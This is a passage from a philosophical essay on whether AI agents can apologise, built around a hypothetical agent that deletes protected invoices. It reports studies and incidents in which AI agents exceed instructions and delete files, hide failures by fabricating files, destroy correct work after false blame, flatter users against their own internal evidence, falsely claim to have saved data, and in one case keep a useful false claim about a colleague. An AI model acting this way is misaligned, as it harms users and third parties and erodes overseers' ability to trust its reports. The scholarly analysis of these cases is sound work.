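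The trained model avoids these puzzles, because it was the same on both days. But it was also the same in every other conversation. If the model did the deleting, an instance helping a stranger with a recipe has as much standing to apologise to Maya as the one she is talking to. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for other reasons, namely that it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have a single character. Still, any tendency to delete protected files is probably in the trained model, and other users will run into it too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) observes that we can say a human counsellor has repeatedly made the same mistake, whereas for a model such a pattern appears only in statistics over many uses. The model is therefore a poor candidate for the one who apologises, even though it is a good place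 to look for the fault.

The persona was also present on both days. It used to look like a weak candidate, since a model can play almost any character for a few lines, but newer experiments have strengthened the case for it. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three open models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. In all three, the most important dimension was how close a character was to the default assistant. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a mind is the machinery that contributes to a model's behaviour while one such persona is active. On this view, every conversation with the assistant involves the same mind, so the mind that apologises on Tuesday is the one that did the wrong on Monday, provided that the assistant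 persona was active then. But some long conversations push a model into a malicious persona. If that had happened on Monday, the assistant would be apologising on Tuesday for what a different character did.

An agent can also lose its persona while the record of it remains. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied agents that run for long periods under an assigned persona. The persona held in all 46 trials in which the agent's standing instructions contained it. Without those instructions, a single automatic message could make the agent revert to the identity of the underlying software, even though the conversation history still contained the persona. Some agents went on chatting normally while giving the software's name as their own. After more conversation, only 1 of 18 agents without the instructions still acted as the persona, compared with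 17 of 17 agents that had them. An agent that has lost its persona might read Monday's log and report that another system did the deletion.

That leaves the product, meaning the persona together with the software that stores logs and feeds them to each new instance. This is close to Chalmers's memory threads, except that he ties a thread to a single conversation, while Maya's agent passes its record from one conversation to the next. The product is also what Maya would name if asked who deleted the invoices. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that a persona can persist merely because "infrastructure remembers it", and asks which process has to live through the consequences of what the character does. If Maya loses a client over the invoices, it is hard to name any process behind the apology that will live through the loss as she will.

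We can't decide between these candidates by reading what a model writes about itself. According to *The Artificial Self*, many models follow the user's cues about what "I" refers to, and telling a model to identify with one thing or another can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five different ideas of what they are, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the instance and the model family. A company could presumably train one model to write "I deleted it" and another to write "an earlier instance deleted it" about the same event.

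There may be no single right answer, and *The Artificial Self* argues that ideas such as responsibility need careful translation before they apply to things that people can copy. For apologies, though, the persona is the best candidate for the one that did the wrong, provided the same model is running and the product has kept an accurate log. Maya dealt with the persona on both days, and its character and record both go back to Monday.

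### Apologising for a forgotten act

Tuesday's instance knows about the deletion only from the log, but people also apologise for things they do not remember doing. A wedding guest who got drunk and insulted the bride's father may learn of it the next morning from a video. If he rings up and says that he remembers nothing but has seen the video and is sorry, hardly anyone would reply that he is in no position to apologise. People would think much worse of him if he refused to apologise because he could not remember.

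An offender normally remembers what she did and, to some extent, why. A good record can show what she did at least as well as memory can. But the guest's video does not show what he was thinking, so he is less able to give the honest account of his motives that Smith wants. An agent may have an advantage here, because its log often includes the reasoning it wrote out before it gave the command, though that reasoning can leave out what actually led to the deletion.

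An apology takes more than a record of the wrong, however. If Maya gave Monday's log to a rival company's model, that model would have the same information, but an apology from it would be absurd. The guest doesn't only know about the insult. Besides the same body, he has the same temper and the same weakness for champagne, and in apologising he owns up to these as well. A new instance of the same model, under the same persona, is linked to Monday's deletion by tendencies like these. Whatever led Monday's instance to delete the invoices is probably still there on Tuesday, and could well lead to another deletion in similar circumstances.

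Tuesday's instance has the character without the memories. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the opposite case, Phineas Gage, a railway worker who kept his memories but lost much of his character after an iron rod passed through his brain. He had been responsible and mild-mannered, and he became impulsive and difficult. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but the usual view is that he remained the same person. If he had apologised after the accident for something he did before it, his friends would surely have accepted that he was the right man to do so. In people, a continuous body connects character and memories, and makes up for the loss of either. Models have no body to do this, so the character they share must really be the same, and the record of what was done must be true.

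*Irresponsible Counselors* holds that a model has no "moral history", because in the next session it neither remembers its harmful advice nor is committed to correcting it. Some products now keep logs, so the claim about memory no longer holds, at least for users who have logging switched on. In the exchange about the lost $130, Copilot was in the position the paper describes, with neither a memory nor a record of the earlier answer. At most, it could properly have offered a conditional apology, saying it was sorry if that answer came from Copilot.

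### Causing harm and being to blame

Even if Tuesday's instance is close enough to the culprit, it may have no blame to accept, because causing a harm is different from being to blame for it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the example of someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. That person may be very sorry that it happened, but it was not their fault.

Keshet thinks that language models are never to blame for what they do, because only an agent that can undertake commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to take an action as its own. A thermometer meets neither condition. Its reading of 22°C means something only to the people who look at it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same class. Picking the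 next token partly at random adds variation but no choice, and a model that writes out its reasoning first is only producing more tokens in the same way.

The argument depends heavily on how models work, but Keshet's description of this is incomplete. The claim that sampling, the random picking of tokens, plays no part in training is true of the first stage, but in training on feedback the model usually produces its own replies, and the process reinforces whatever led to the better ones. This does not give a model commitments, but it means that the model has learned more than "statistical regularities in language use". Keshet also allows that meaning of the required kind may have a physical basis. The absence of commitments from a low-level description therefore cannot rule them out, since they would be absent from a description of neurons too. The claim that there is no evidence of self-attribution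 is too strong now that Li and colleagues have found several models that track which messages are their own and act on it.

Magnus and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the purpose of apologies. An apology repairs a relationship, and whoever accepts it treats the offender as accountable and able to choose to behave better. Each side has to recognise the other as a moral agent. They cite Smith's imagined apology to his dog for neglecting it. The apology could mean a good deal to Smith, but the dog could never apologise to him, and they think chatbots are in the dog's position. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds the same one-sidedness in conversation generally. People keep score of what each speaker has committed to, and they can assess a model's output in this way, but the model keeps no score itself. On this view, Maya can still hold Tuesday's apology against the agent next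 month.

One common reason for denying that machines can be moral agents is that they are not conscious. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that they would not need to be. On Semler's account, a moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and none of these requires conscious experience. For example, believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, but the belief can lead someone to pack a passport for a trip to Zurich. Semler does not claim that any existing system has all four capacities. Toddlers can act but lack moral concepts, and Maya's agent might also lack some of the four.

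Other philosophers propose tests that a system could pass. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, would hold an AI system accountable if it had strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and thinks experiments can show whether it has them. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, considers the inner workings of language models too opaque for the older criteria and suggests ten functional ones, including moral concordance and sensitivity to context. Tests like these allow for degrees, as Williams and Bayne do for assertion. An agent might be accountable for ignoring a plain instruction about invoices but not for a subtle breach of confidence.

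In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask instead whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, which they treat as a separate question from whether the systems are blameworthy. They doubt that blame could harm an AI system, and they reject the idea that it is good to make the guilty suffer. But blame also changes how its target behaves in future. They conclude that there is some reason to blame AI systems that have goals and can act on them, though other reasons may outweigh it. Maya's complaint could change the agent's behaviour in this way if the software saved it in the agent's notes. This supports her blaming the agent more than it supports the agent's apology, because blaming the agent can be useful even if "it was my fault" is false, while an apology that accepts blame requires that sentence to be true.

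### Conditions for a suitable offender

In *AI Apology*, the computer scientists Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on apologies by robots and chatbots and set out what an AI system would need in order to apologise. It must be "a suitable representative for the blame", meaning that it caused the offence, by acting or failing to act, and is accountable. They define accountable as understanding and controlling its actions. The system must also be able to compose an apology that accurately represents what it believes, and be disposed to do something about the offence.

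They derive three capabilities from this. Attribution is tracing the harm to the system's own behaviour and seeing how that behaviour conflicted with what the user needed. Explanation is giving an account of the decision that shows what went wrong. Adaptation is changing future behaviour to repair the damage or avoid repeating it. A system that apologises without waiting for a complaint also needs detection, because it has to notice the offence on its own.

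Tuesday's instance does fairly well by this list. Maya reported the loss, so the instance did not have to detect it. The log and her complaint contain what it needs to attribute the loss. If the log shows that the agent took the invoices for duplicates, the instance can explain the decision to delete them. It could adapt by asking before it deletes anything else.

The list covers control in less detail, although Harland and colleagues make control part of being accountable. Monday's deletion could have happened in several ways. A fault in the file system might have removed more than the agent's command named. The instruction about the invoices might have dropped out of the context window during a long session. Or the agent might have had the instruction in its window and deleted the invoices anyway because that was the quickest way to free up space. The agent caused the loss in each case,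 but it seems it could be to blame only in the last.

Researchers can investigate this by rerunning Monday's session many times with small changes, which is impossible with people. If a reminder about the invoices reliably prevented the deletion, the agent's conduct would depend on the kind of reason Maya had given it, which is at least a modest form of control. If it deleted the invoices just as often whatever she wrote, "it was my fault" would fit little better than it does when a person causes damage during a seizure. Keshet would not accept even the first result as showing responsibility, because a system can behave in line with reasons without recognising them as reasons. But the reruns would still separate failures for which an apology makes some sense from those that call only for a repair.

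### Apologising for the company

The agent is rarely the only party involved. Harland and colleagues give the example of a waiter, Taylor, who carelessly spills hot coffee over a customer's book while looking at a phone, and apologises for it. If the tray had broken because the café's owner bought the cheapest one available, Taylor might still say sorry, but the owner would be to blame. In Maya's case, one company trained a model that sometimes ignores instructions, and perhaps another sold it as an agent that could delete files without asking. Maya gave it access to her computer.

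*Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that, as people now design these systems, responsibility for what agents do is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". The people around an agent tend to treat its owner as responsible, but the agent does not reliably behave as if it were accountable to the owner. When agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. Keshet says more simply that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions. This excludes the model but leaves open which of the others owes Maya an apology.

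In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show how hard it could become to identify the system that did the wrong. They imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the new connection.

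Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, as a lasting unit with its own goals. A human apology to the contractor would require only thin identity, but an apology from the guilty AI agent would also require thick identity. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued in its own name. If such a company apologised to Maya, the apology would at least come from a party that could pay for the invoices.

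As things are, she may well get an apology from the model and none from the developer. Could the model's apology count as the developer's? Smith thinks apologies from companies and governments can be profoundly significant, but often don't convey everything an individual's apology does. A company's spokesperson need not have done anything wrong herself, but she needs the authority to speak for the company, and the company has to accept the blame she accepts in its name. xAI had not given Grok that authority, but a developer could give it to a model, for instance by announcing that its agent's apologies for lost files count as the company's own.

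Even then, the apology would probably fall short on two of Smith's elements, a full record of the facts and redress. Maya's agent could describe what happened on her computer, but it would probably have no record of who decided to sell an agent that deletes files without asking, or whether anyone warned against it. It could offer compensation only if the company had arranged for this. A human spokesperson might know as little at first, but she can usually find out. Smith also warns that collective apologies can let individual wrongdoers obscure their personal blame. An automatic apology could make this easier, because nobody at the company needs to know that Maya complained, whereas when a chief executive apologises, at least one person has to face the public.

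This supports the charge that a model's apology shields the company behind it, and Smith describes motives that make the charge plausible. Some American lawyers recommend apologies as a tactic and insist that "I'm sorry" admits no fault. Among nineteen medical malpractice cases, 91% of those in which the defendants apologised were settled, compared with 38% of the others. The sample is tiny, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Smith also cites advice that companies use a baby-faced spokesperson for minor offences and a mature-faced one for grave ones. None of this evidence concerns language models, so it shows why a company might want its chatbot to apologise, but not that users then stop complaining.

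Magnus and colleagues argue that designers also benefit when users know who or what is responsible for a chatbot's failures, because this helps designers comply with regulations and build well-placed trust. Blaming the chatbot may also fail as a legal defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

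The charge is most convincing against apologies that stop at "I'm sorry, that was my mistake", because the system blames only itself and doesn't mention anyone who could pay for the loss. Tuesday's instance could instead write that it deleted the invoices and that the company had allowed it to delete files without asking, and tell Maya where she can claim for the loss. Whether it does depends largely on the company, which chooses the model and writes its instructions.

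## Can a model recognise that it did wrong?

An agent has to recognise what it did to Maya before it can tell her where to claim for her invoices. Six of Smith's elements concern recognition: establishing the facts, identifying each harm, naming the principles broken, sharing the victim's commitment to those principles, treating her as a moral interlocutor, and delivering the apology to her. After reading Monday's log, Maya's agent could write a paragraph that seems to meet all six, but it might write the same paragraph if she had made the whole story up.

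### Apologies for things that never happened

The blog AI Weirdness describes new conversations, with no chat history, in which ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given. In one, the user said that a start-up had followed ChatGPT's advice and hired a giraffe as chief executive, and that the board wanted an explanation and a formal apology. ChatGPT said it was "genuinely sorry" and that it had paid too much attention to charisma and too little to executive competence. It also apologised for recommending that the user trade a cow for three beans, and for releasing tyrannosaurs in Central Park, which it claimed to be leading out with robotic ducks.

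These examples are funny but weak evidence, since a person with a sense of humour might have answered in the same spirit. The complaint about radishes is stronger evidence because it wasn't absurd. The author said ChatGPT had recommended planting them too late in the season. ChatGPT apologised, explained that it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future.

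A gardening adviser might also take a client's word for advice she had forgotten giving, and apologise for it in good faith. But she would not go on to make up the reasoning behind it, as ChatGPT did after the user complained. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside apologies. When users described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented a past for itself on about 40% of turns, claiming, for example, to have volunteered on a youth crisis line.

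The AI Weirdness demonstration supports the claim that a specific, well-explained apology is no evidence that anything happened. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that all of ChatGPT's apologies are fictions of this sort, because an apology that draws on a log could be different. A few conversations with one product also can't show how often models invent such apologies.

### How often models apologise under pressure

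Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied apologies on a much larger scale. They prepared 210 questions, on subjects from health to history, that asked for facts, explanations or advice. They put these to 14 models and replied to each answer with a templated objection. There were six types of objection, including that the answer was false and that the model was not qualified to advise. The objections also came in three strengths, from mild ("I don't think that's quite right") to strong ("That's completely false").

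The 2,310 scenarios produced 32,340 replies. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. An apology is therefore very weak evidence that a model has changed its answer.

The models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections, 33.1% of replies to medium ones and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The strong objections gave no more evidence than the mild ones, so the models were responding to tone. Shop assistants likewise apologise more to angry customers than to puzzled ones. Alnasser and colleagues describe the models' apologies as mainly social repair, which smooths over the disagreement without showing that the model has reconsidered.

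The models differed a great deal, and the differences did not follow their size or general ability. When they apologised, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their original claim more than 85% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B abandoned theirs more than half the time. Across all replies, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of cases and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Being told that a fact was wrong raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's usual rate of keeping its claim by 23 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek 7B's by 25.

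Some of the apologies in the 59% may not be empty, because a model is often right to keep its claim. Two other models checked the first answers to the factual questions and rated about 96% of them correct. A model can keep a correct answer and apologise for having been unclear without contradicting itself. In one exchange included in the 59%, the user told a model to stop presenting false information as fact, and it replied, "I apologize if there was a misunderstanding", before repeating that oxygen has atomic number 8. In another, the user doubted a model's date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, and it replied "You are right!", gave 1989 again and added "My apologies for the error". That can't be an apology for unclear wording, because the model admitted an error and then repeated the supposed error as the truth.

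A model isn't always wrong to give way when a user objects. In a conversation about migraines that occurred three or four times a week, the user objected that the model's advice could cause real harm. The model apologised and said that migraines this frequent needed professional evaluation, which may well have been better advice than its first answer. Nearly three quarters of the scenarios involved explanations or advice, which have no single correct answer against which to judge an apology.

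The researchers also chose the objections regardless of whether the first answer was right, and did not compare apologies for wrong answers with apologies for right ones. That comparison would be much better evidence of whether models recognise their own mistakes.

### False blame and real errors

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested one half of this with agents in situations closer to Maya's. In each of 365 tasks, the agent's work was correct, but it then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent had evidence in its files supporting the work, but couldn't access the fact that would have refuted the accusation, which was, for example, on another company's dashboard. It should therefore have left the work alone and asked for the missing evidence.

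Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least part of the false blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, Grok 4.5 in 29%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41% and the small model Qwen 3.5 9B in 68.7%. Agents that accepted false blame damaged correct work when they tried to fix the supposed mistake. In the worst case, a model did this in 60% of its runs. Some agents damaged correct work without admitting any fault. In one task, a senior colleague blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and that there was no replacement, but removed it anyway.

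Mao and colleagues then gave two of the models a written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before they undid verified work. The rule cut the share of runs in which the models accepted blame from 39% to 17%. Evidently the models could weigh the evidence better than they had been, at least when told to.

Mao and colleagues did not test justified accusations, so an agent that denied every accusation would look perfect on this test. They note that their design could include justified accusations. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that false confessions also vary widely between models.

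The evidence on real errors is less systematic. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks they could not complete as asked, for instance because a source was unavailable. Agents built on 11 popular models typically hid the failure by guessing results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. Instructions to behave better helped only a little.

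Models can admit real errors in detail once someone has caught them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave a researcher accurate tables along with three false or unsupported claims about a study's design. The researcher challenged inconsistencies in its account and checked the source documents. The model then listed each thing it had made up and ended, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Unlike ChatGPT's apology for the radishes, this admission matched the record, but it is only one case.

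These findings come from different models, so together they don't describe any single system. But a tendency to tell users what they want to hear would produce both kinds of failure. An agent with that tendency would hide its mistakes from a user who expected good news and accept blame from a user who was already complaining.

### Apology as flattery

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work that traced it partly to training on human feedback, because the people who compare replies sometimes prefer an agreeable one to an accurate one. Such training is likely to encourage apologies, since they are pleasant to receive and easy to produce.

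Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbot apologies are insincere because chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it has any grounds. If a person did the same, perhaps to smooth things over, we might take it as a polite gesture but not as a sincere apology. They think the case against the chatbot is even stronger, because it does not even want to smooth things over. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophancy" on similar grounds, since a sycophant flatters people for personal advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. The main argument does not depend on whether chatbots have motives, because an apology that would have been the same whatever had happened does not express recognition of what happened.

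The argument is good against a system that apologises whatever the facts, but Mao and colleagues' results show that this describes some current models poorly. A person can also have this habit without all of their apologies being insincere. Many people say sorry when a stranger bumps into them, and they can still apologise sincerely to a friend whose birthday they forgot. The habit does give the friend a reason to look for other evidence that the apology is sincere.

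One could look for that evidence in Maya's agent by changing the facts and keeping the complaint the same. One instance would get the real log and another a log in which the invoices are still there, and Maya would complain to both in the same words. If only the first apologises, the apology depends on what happened. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tested for sycophantic agreement only on questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. One could similarly ask an instance, without complaining, whether the log shows any fault. If it finds none and a second instance apologises as soon as Maya objects, her complaint produced the apology.

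That would still leave open whether the second instance was insincere or had come to accept her version. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gives some evidence about what happens inside a model when it gives in. In twelve openly available models, the same small set of components signalled that a statement was wrong, whether the model was assessing the statement on its own or a user was pressing it to agree. Disabling these components in a small model raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but hardly affected its factual accuracy. Pandey concludes that such models register the error and agree anyway.

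This makes the apology about the Berlin Wall look worse than the one about radishes. A model that admits an error about 1989 probably still represents 1989 as correct, which is about as close as a language model can come to saying something it does not believe. The radish apology is better described as careless, because ChatGPT had no way to check whether it had given the advice. Pandey's results don't cover claims of that kind.

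In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for its chat assistant, Anthropic asks Claude to own its mistakes and fix them, but with "accountability without self-abasement, excessive apology, self-critique, or surrender". If the instruction works, an apology from Claude should be more informative, because Claude will not apologise to everyone who complains. Politeness makes it hard to say exactly when an apology becomes excessive. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the same sympathetic reply can be good communication in one conversation and flattery in another.

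### Naming the separate harms

Maya's agent could leave a wrong out of its apology as easily as Anna could have left out her lie. The agent deleted the invoices and ignored an explicit instruction. If it then reported that the job was done without mentioning the deletion, it also misled Maya. She might complain only about the missing files, but to meet Smith's fourth element, the agent would have to identify the other wrongs itself.

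Many tests of moral judgement would not show whether a model can recognise its own wrongdoing. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise such tests for relying too much on ready-made cases with the moral features already highlighted. They propose testing whether models can identify those features themselves and notice when they need more information. Their results suggest that models have trouble picking out what matters morally when a case also includes irrelevant detail, which makes up most of an agent's log.

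The agent would face a related difficulty with errors that are not moral. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that detecting an error, locating it and correcting it are separate abilities. A complaint leaves the agent little to detect, but it may not help much with locating the error. If the agent locates the wrong error, its apology will be for Smith's "wrong wrong". Maya also should not put much trust in the agent's account of why it went wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared models' explanations of an error with how accurate and confident the same models were in other sessions, and found that the two can fail to match. A plausible explanation may therefore not describe any lasting weakness in the model.

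### Stating a principle and holding it

Gemini's apology for the story about the surgeon mentioned historical stereotypes, and Maya's agent could easily write that it should respect the limits a user sets. Models are good at explaining why something was wrong, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". But Smith also wants the offender to hold the same principle as the victim, and someone can explain a principle very well without holding it, as a defence lawyer may do. Magnus and colleagues expect that chatbots may eventually identify the principles that make particular harms wrong, but they find it unclear how a chatbot could share a commitment to those principles.

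*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Haas and colleagues on why good moral answers are weak evidence here. A model may be reproducing patterns from its training text instead of reasoning about the case, which they call the facsimile problem. It may also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one. This second problem seems to me the greater obstacle to sharing a principle. If the agent agrees with Maya that her instructions should bind it, but would agree as readily with a user who thought instructions were only suggestions, it doesn't share a principle with either of them.

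Someone who holds a principle should apply it the same way when only the wording of a case changes, and should respond when something morally relevant changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models for roughly this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. In one of three scenarios, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already refused an upgrade because of the cost. The researchers worded each scenario in five ways, keeping all the morally relevant facts, and raised the stakes in five steps, which for the support agent meant raising the plan's price. They ran every combination 100 times.

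At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. But Sonnet 4.6 also recommended the expensive plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who cared about the customer's budget.

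In another scenario, where a customer asked a financial service about its data policy, the same model almost always gave the details, however sensitive the data. It still insisted on giving them when the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. The model was consistent, but it kept favouring openness after the reason for it had gone, so consistency is not enough either.

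Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability, and their data fit both. The models may have a stable policy that differences in wording partly obscure, or they may have no policy at all. People's choices also depend somewhat on wording, so a model need not be perfectly consistent to count as holding a principle. But if rewording can reverse what the agent does, Maya can't learn much from a single reply in which it agrees with her principle.

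One could also question the model about its reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's moral argument, on the theory that mere imitation of reasoning should fail under specific questions. But a sycophantic model may abandon even a sound argument when someone objects, so the questioner would need to include some bad objections and see whether the model rejects them. Researchers can also trace some causes of an answer inside smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict is based on the morally relevant considerations.

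The most convincing evidence would come from cases where nobody mentions the principle and breaking it would be convenient. If Maya's agent respected other users' limits when ignoring them was the quickest way to finish, and criticised another agent for ignoring them, it would be reasonable to say the agent held the principle, at least in a functional sense. This would not show whether it also feels any attachment to the principle.

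### Whom the apology reaches

Smith wants the victim to be able to question the offender. A chatbot seems well suited to this because it will answer questions for as long as the user asks them, but Alnasser and colleagues found that 85% of replies validated the user in some way and only 2.3% openly pushed back. Agreeing with everything Maya says is a poor way to treat her as a moral agent, because her judgement makes no difference if the agent would have agreed with any account she gave. Ben would learn more about Anna's respect for him if she admitted that she had lied but denied having damaged the bicycle before. Models are not good at such mixed answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when they correct a user's false statement, they tend to include so much affirmation that the user may miss the correction.

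Delivering an apology is harder still, because a chatbot's apology goes to whoever is typing, and that person may not be the victim. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reports on sexualized pictures that Grok made of women and children without their consent. Grok addressed its apology to the "community" of users, some of whom had asked for such pictures. Even if its regret had been real, the apology would have gone to the wrong people. In an ordinary chat window, a chatbot usually cannot reach anyone but the user.

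Agents can often reach people other than their user, since they can send emails and post messages. They may have good reason to ask before contacting those people, so an agent that tells only its user about a mistake has not necessarily failed to recognise whom it wronged. But in one run that *Trilemma* (2026) describes, the agent could easily have corrected its mistake where it had made it. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, represented an employee called Alice. To get her the assignment she wanted, it posted in a shared channel that she had never done a staged rollout (a gradual release of new software), when she had done two. A colleague, Dan, quoted the claim as a reason for keeping her off a different project, and another employee's agent repeated it. Alice's agent recognised that the statement was false and considered a public correction, but kept the claim because it was useful.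 It told Alice plainly what it had done but left the message in the channel.

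## Can a model commit itself to acting differently?

Alice's agent admitted the false claim to Alice but left it in the channel, where her colleagues could still read it. Smith's tenth element, reform and redress, requires more than admission. The offender must not repeat the wrong and must repair the harm as far as she can. Smith says redress should be in proportion to the harm and need not satisfy an unreasonable victim. He sets no such limits on reform, and he counts the offender's later behaviour among the most meaningful aspects of almost any apology. In his view, a hospital that apologises for malpractice and changes what caused the injury has given a different apology from one that leaves the cause alone.

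Harland and colleagues divide the same requirement into three parts. Their careless waiter, Taylor, says that the phone will stay out of reach from now on (reform), offers to replace the book (repair), and then does both (demonstration). A language model can easily produce the statement and the offer, since both are only words. Maya's agent can tell her that it will never again delete files she has protected, and that it will try to recover the invoices. It is much less clear what would make the first statement true next week.

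### Promises that nothing can keep

Someone who makes a commitment has to do something now that affects how they act later. Suppose Maya's agent keeps no notes and promises on Tuesday that it will always ask before deleting anything. On Wednesday a new instance starts with an empty context window, so the promise has no effect on it, and it is as likely to delete protected files as Monday's instance was.

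Memory would solve only part of the problem, because an instance with the promise in its context window might still act differently under another prompt. The operator might tell it that speed matters most, or Maya might word a request in an unusual way. Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone can reverse what a model does, and a promise that lasts only until someone phrases a task differently is of little use to Maya.

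*Empty Commitments* measured how often models make promises that they have no means of keeping. It used 293 requests for later action, such as sending a reminder tomorrow or remembering a shellfish allergy for next time. In the simplest set-up, the models had no tools and no information about what would happen after their reply. Four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies. In 37.2% they promised something that nothing in the set-up could carry out, and in 8.7% they reported an action that had not happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% and usually told the user plainly that it could not do what they asked.

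The small models did worst on requests to remember something for next time, where they failed in 82% of replies. Even with a working memory tool, they said in 10.4% of replies that they had saved a preference when they had saved nothing.

These requests did not follow any wrongdoing, but apologies also often end with "I'll remember that next time." Some of the failures seem to come from ignorance. When the researchers added a short paragraph saying that the model would not run between messages or remember past conversations, the small models' failure rate fell to 25%. The remaining failures are harder to excuse, because those models made the promises despite having the facts in their context window.

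A model without memory could avoid this fault by being candid. Maya's agent could say that it should not have deleted the invoices, that it will not remember this conversation, and that she should add a rule to its instructions. This apology would be incomplete on Smith's list because it promises no reform, but it might still be sincere.

### Apologies with no future

Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, considers the view that an apology works because the offender pledges to reform. This view explains why a victim wants more than information about the offender's feelings, and why an apology seems insincere if the offender intends to repeat the offence. But some sincere apologies do not seem to contain a pledge. Someone may apologise to a dying friend for having waited too long to do what she asked. They will have no further dealings, but this doesn't seem to matter because the apology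 is about the past. A dying offender can also apologise, although he has no future conduct to pledge. Helmreich's other example is two strangers who will never meet again. If one wrongs the other, he owes an apology, and it can still make a difference.

An instance whose conversation is about to end is in some ways like the dying offender. If he can apologise sincerely with an hour to live, an instance's apology is not insincere merely because the instance will not be running tomorrow.

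The comparison with a dying man works less well for the persona, which seemed the best candidate for the party that wronged Maya. A dying man will not wrong anyone again, but the persona will be working in a very large number of conversations tomorrow, perhaps including one of Maya's, still with whatever tendency led to the deletion. It is more like a man who apologises every evening for driving too fast and has forgotten it by morning, whose friends might believe every apology and still not let him drive.

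### Apology as a stance

Helmreich's own account starts from how an offender treats the victim after the wrong. Suppose Albie takes Annie's book without asking, returns it a week later and behaves towards her exactly as before. He is acting as though taking her book was acceptable, whatever he privately thinks. Helmreich compares him to a man in a café whose companion shouts abuse at the server. If the man resumes the conversation, he acts as though the abuse was acceptable, even if he was appalled by it. Acting this way mistreats the victim further, and an apology is meant to end that mistreatment.

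Giving the victim information is not enough for an apology. Helmreich imagines Jill questioning Jack, who has revealed her secret. Jack agrees that he did it, that it was wrong, that he regrets it because it was wrong, and that he will not do it again. He has told her most of what an ideal apology would convey, but he has not apologised. A user could easily get the same answers by questioning a chatbot, and on Helmreich's view they would not be an apology either.

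Compensation alone is also not enough, because if Albie pays for a new copy of the book, he does exactly what he would do if he thought he could take people's things as long as he paid afterwards. Smith describes a real case of a woman whose employers fired her days after she told them she was pregnant. She had a strong legal case and could have used the money, but what she wanted was for them to admit the wrong and promise never to repeat it, and she did not sue.

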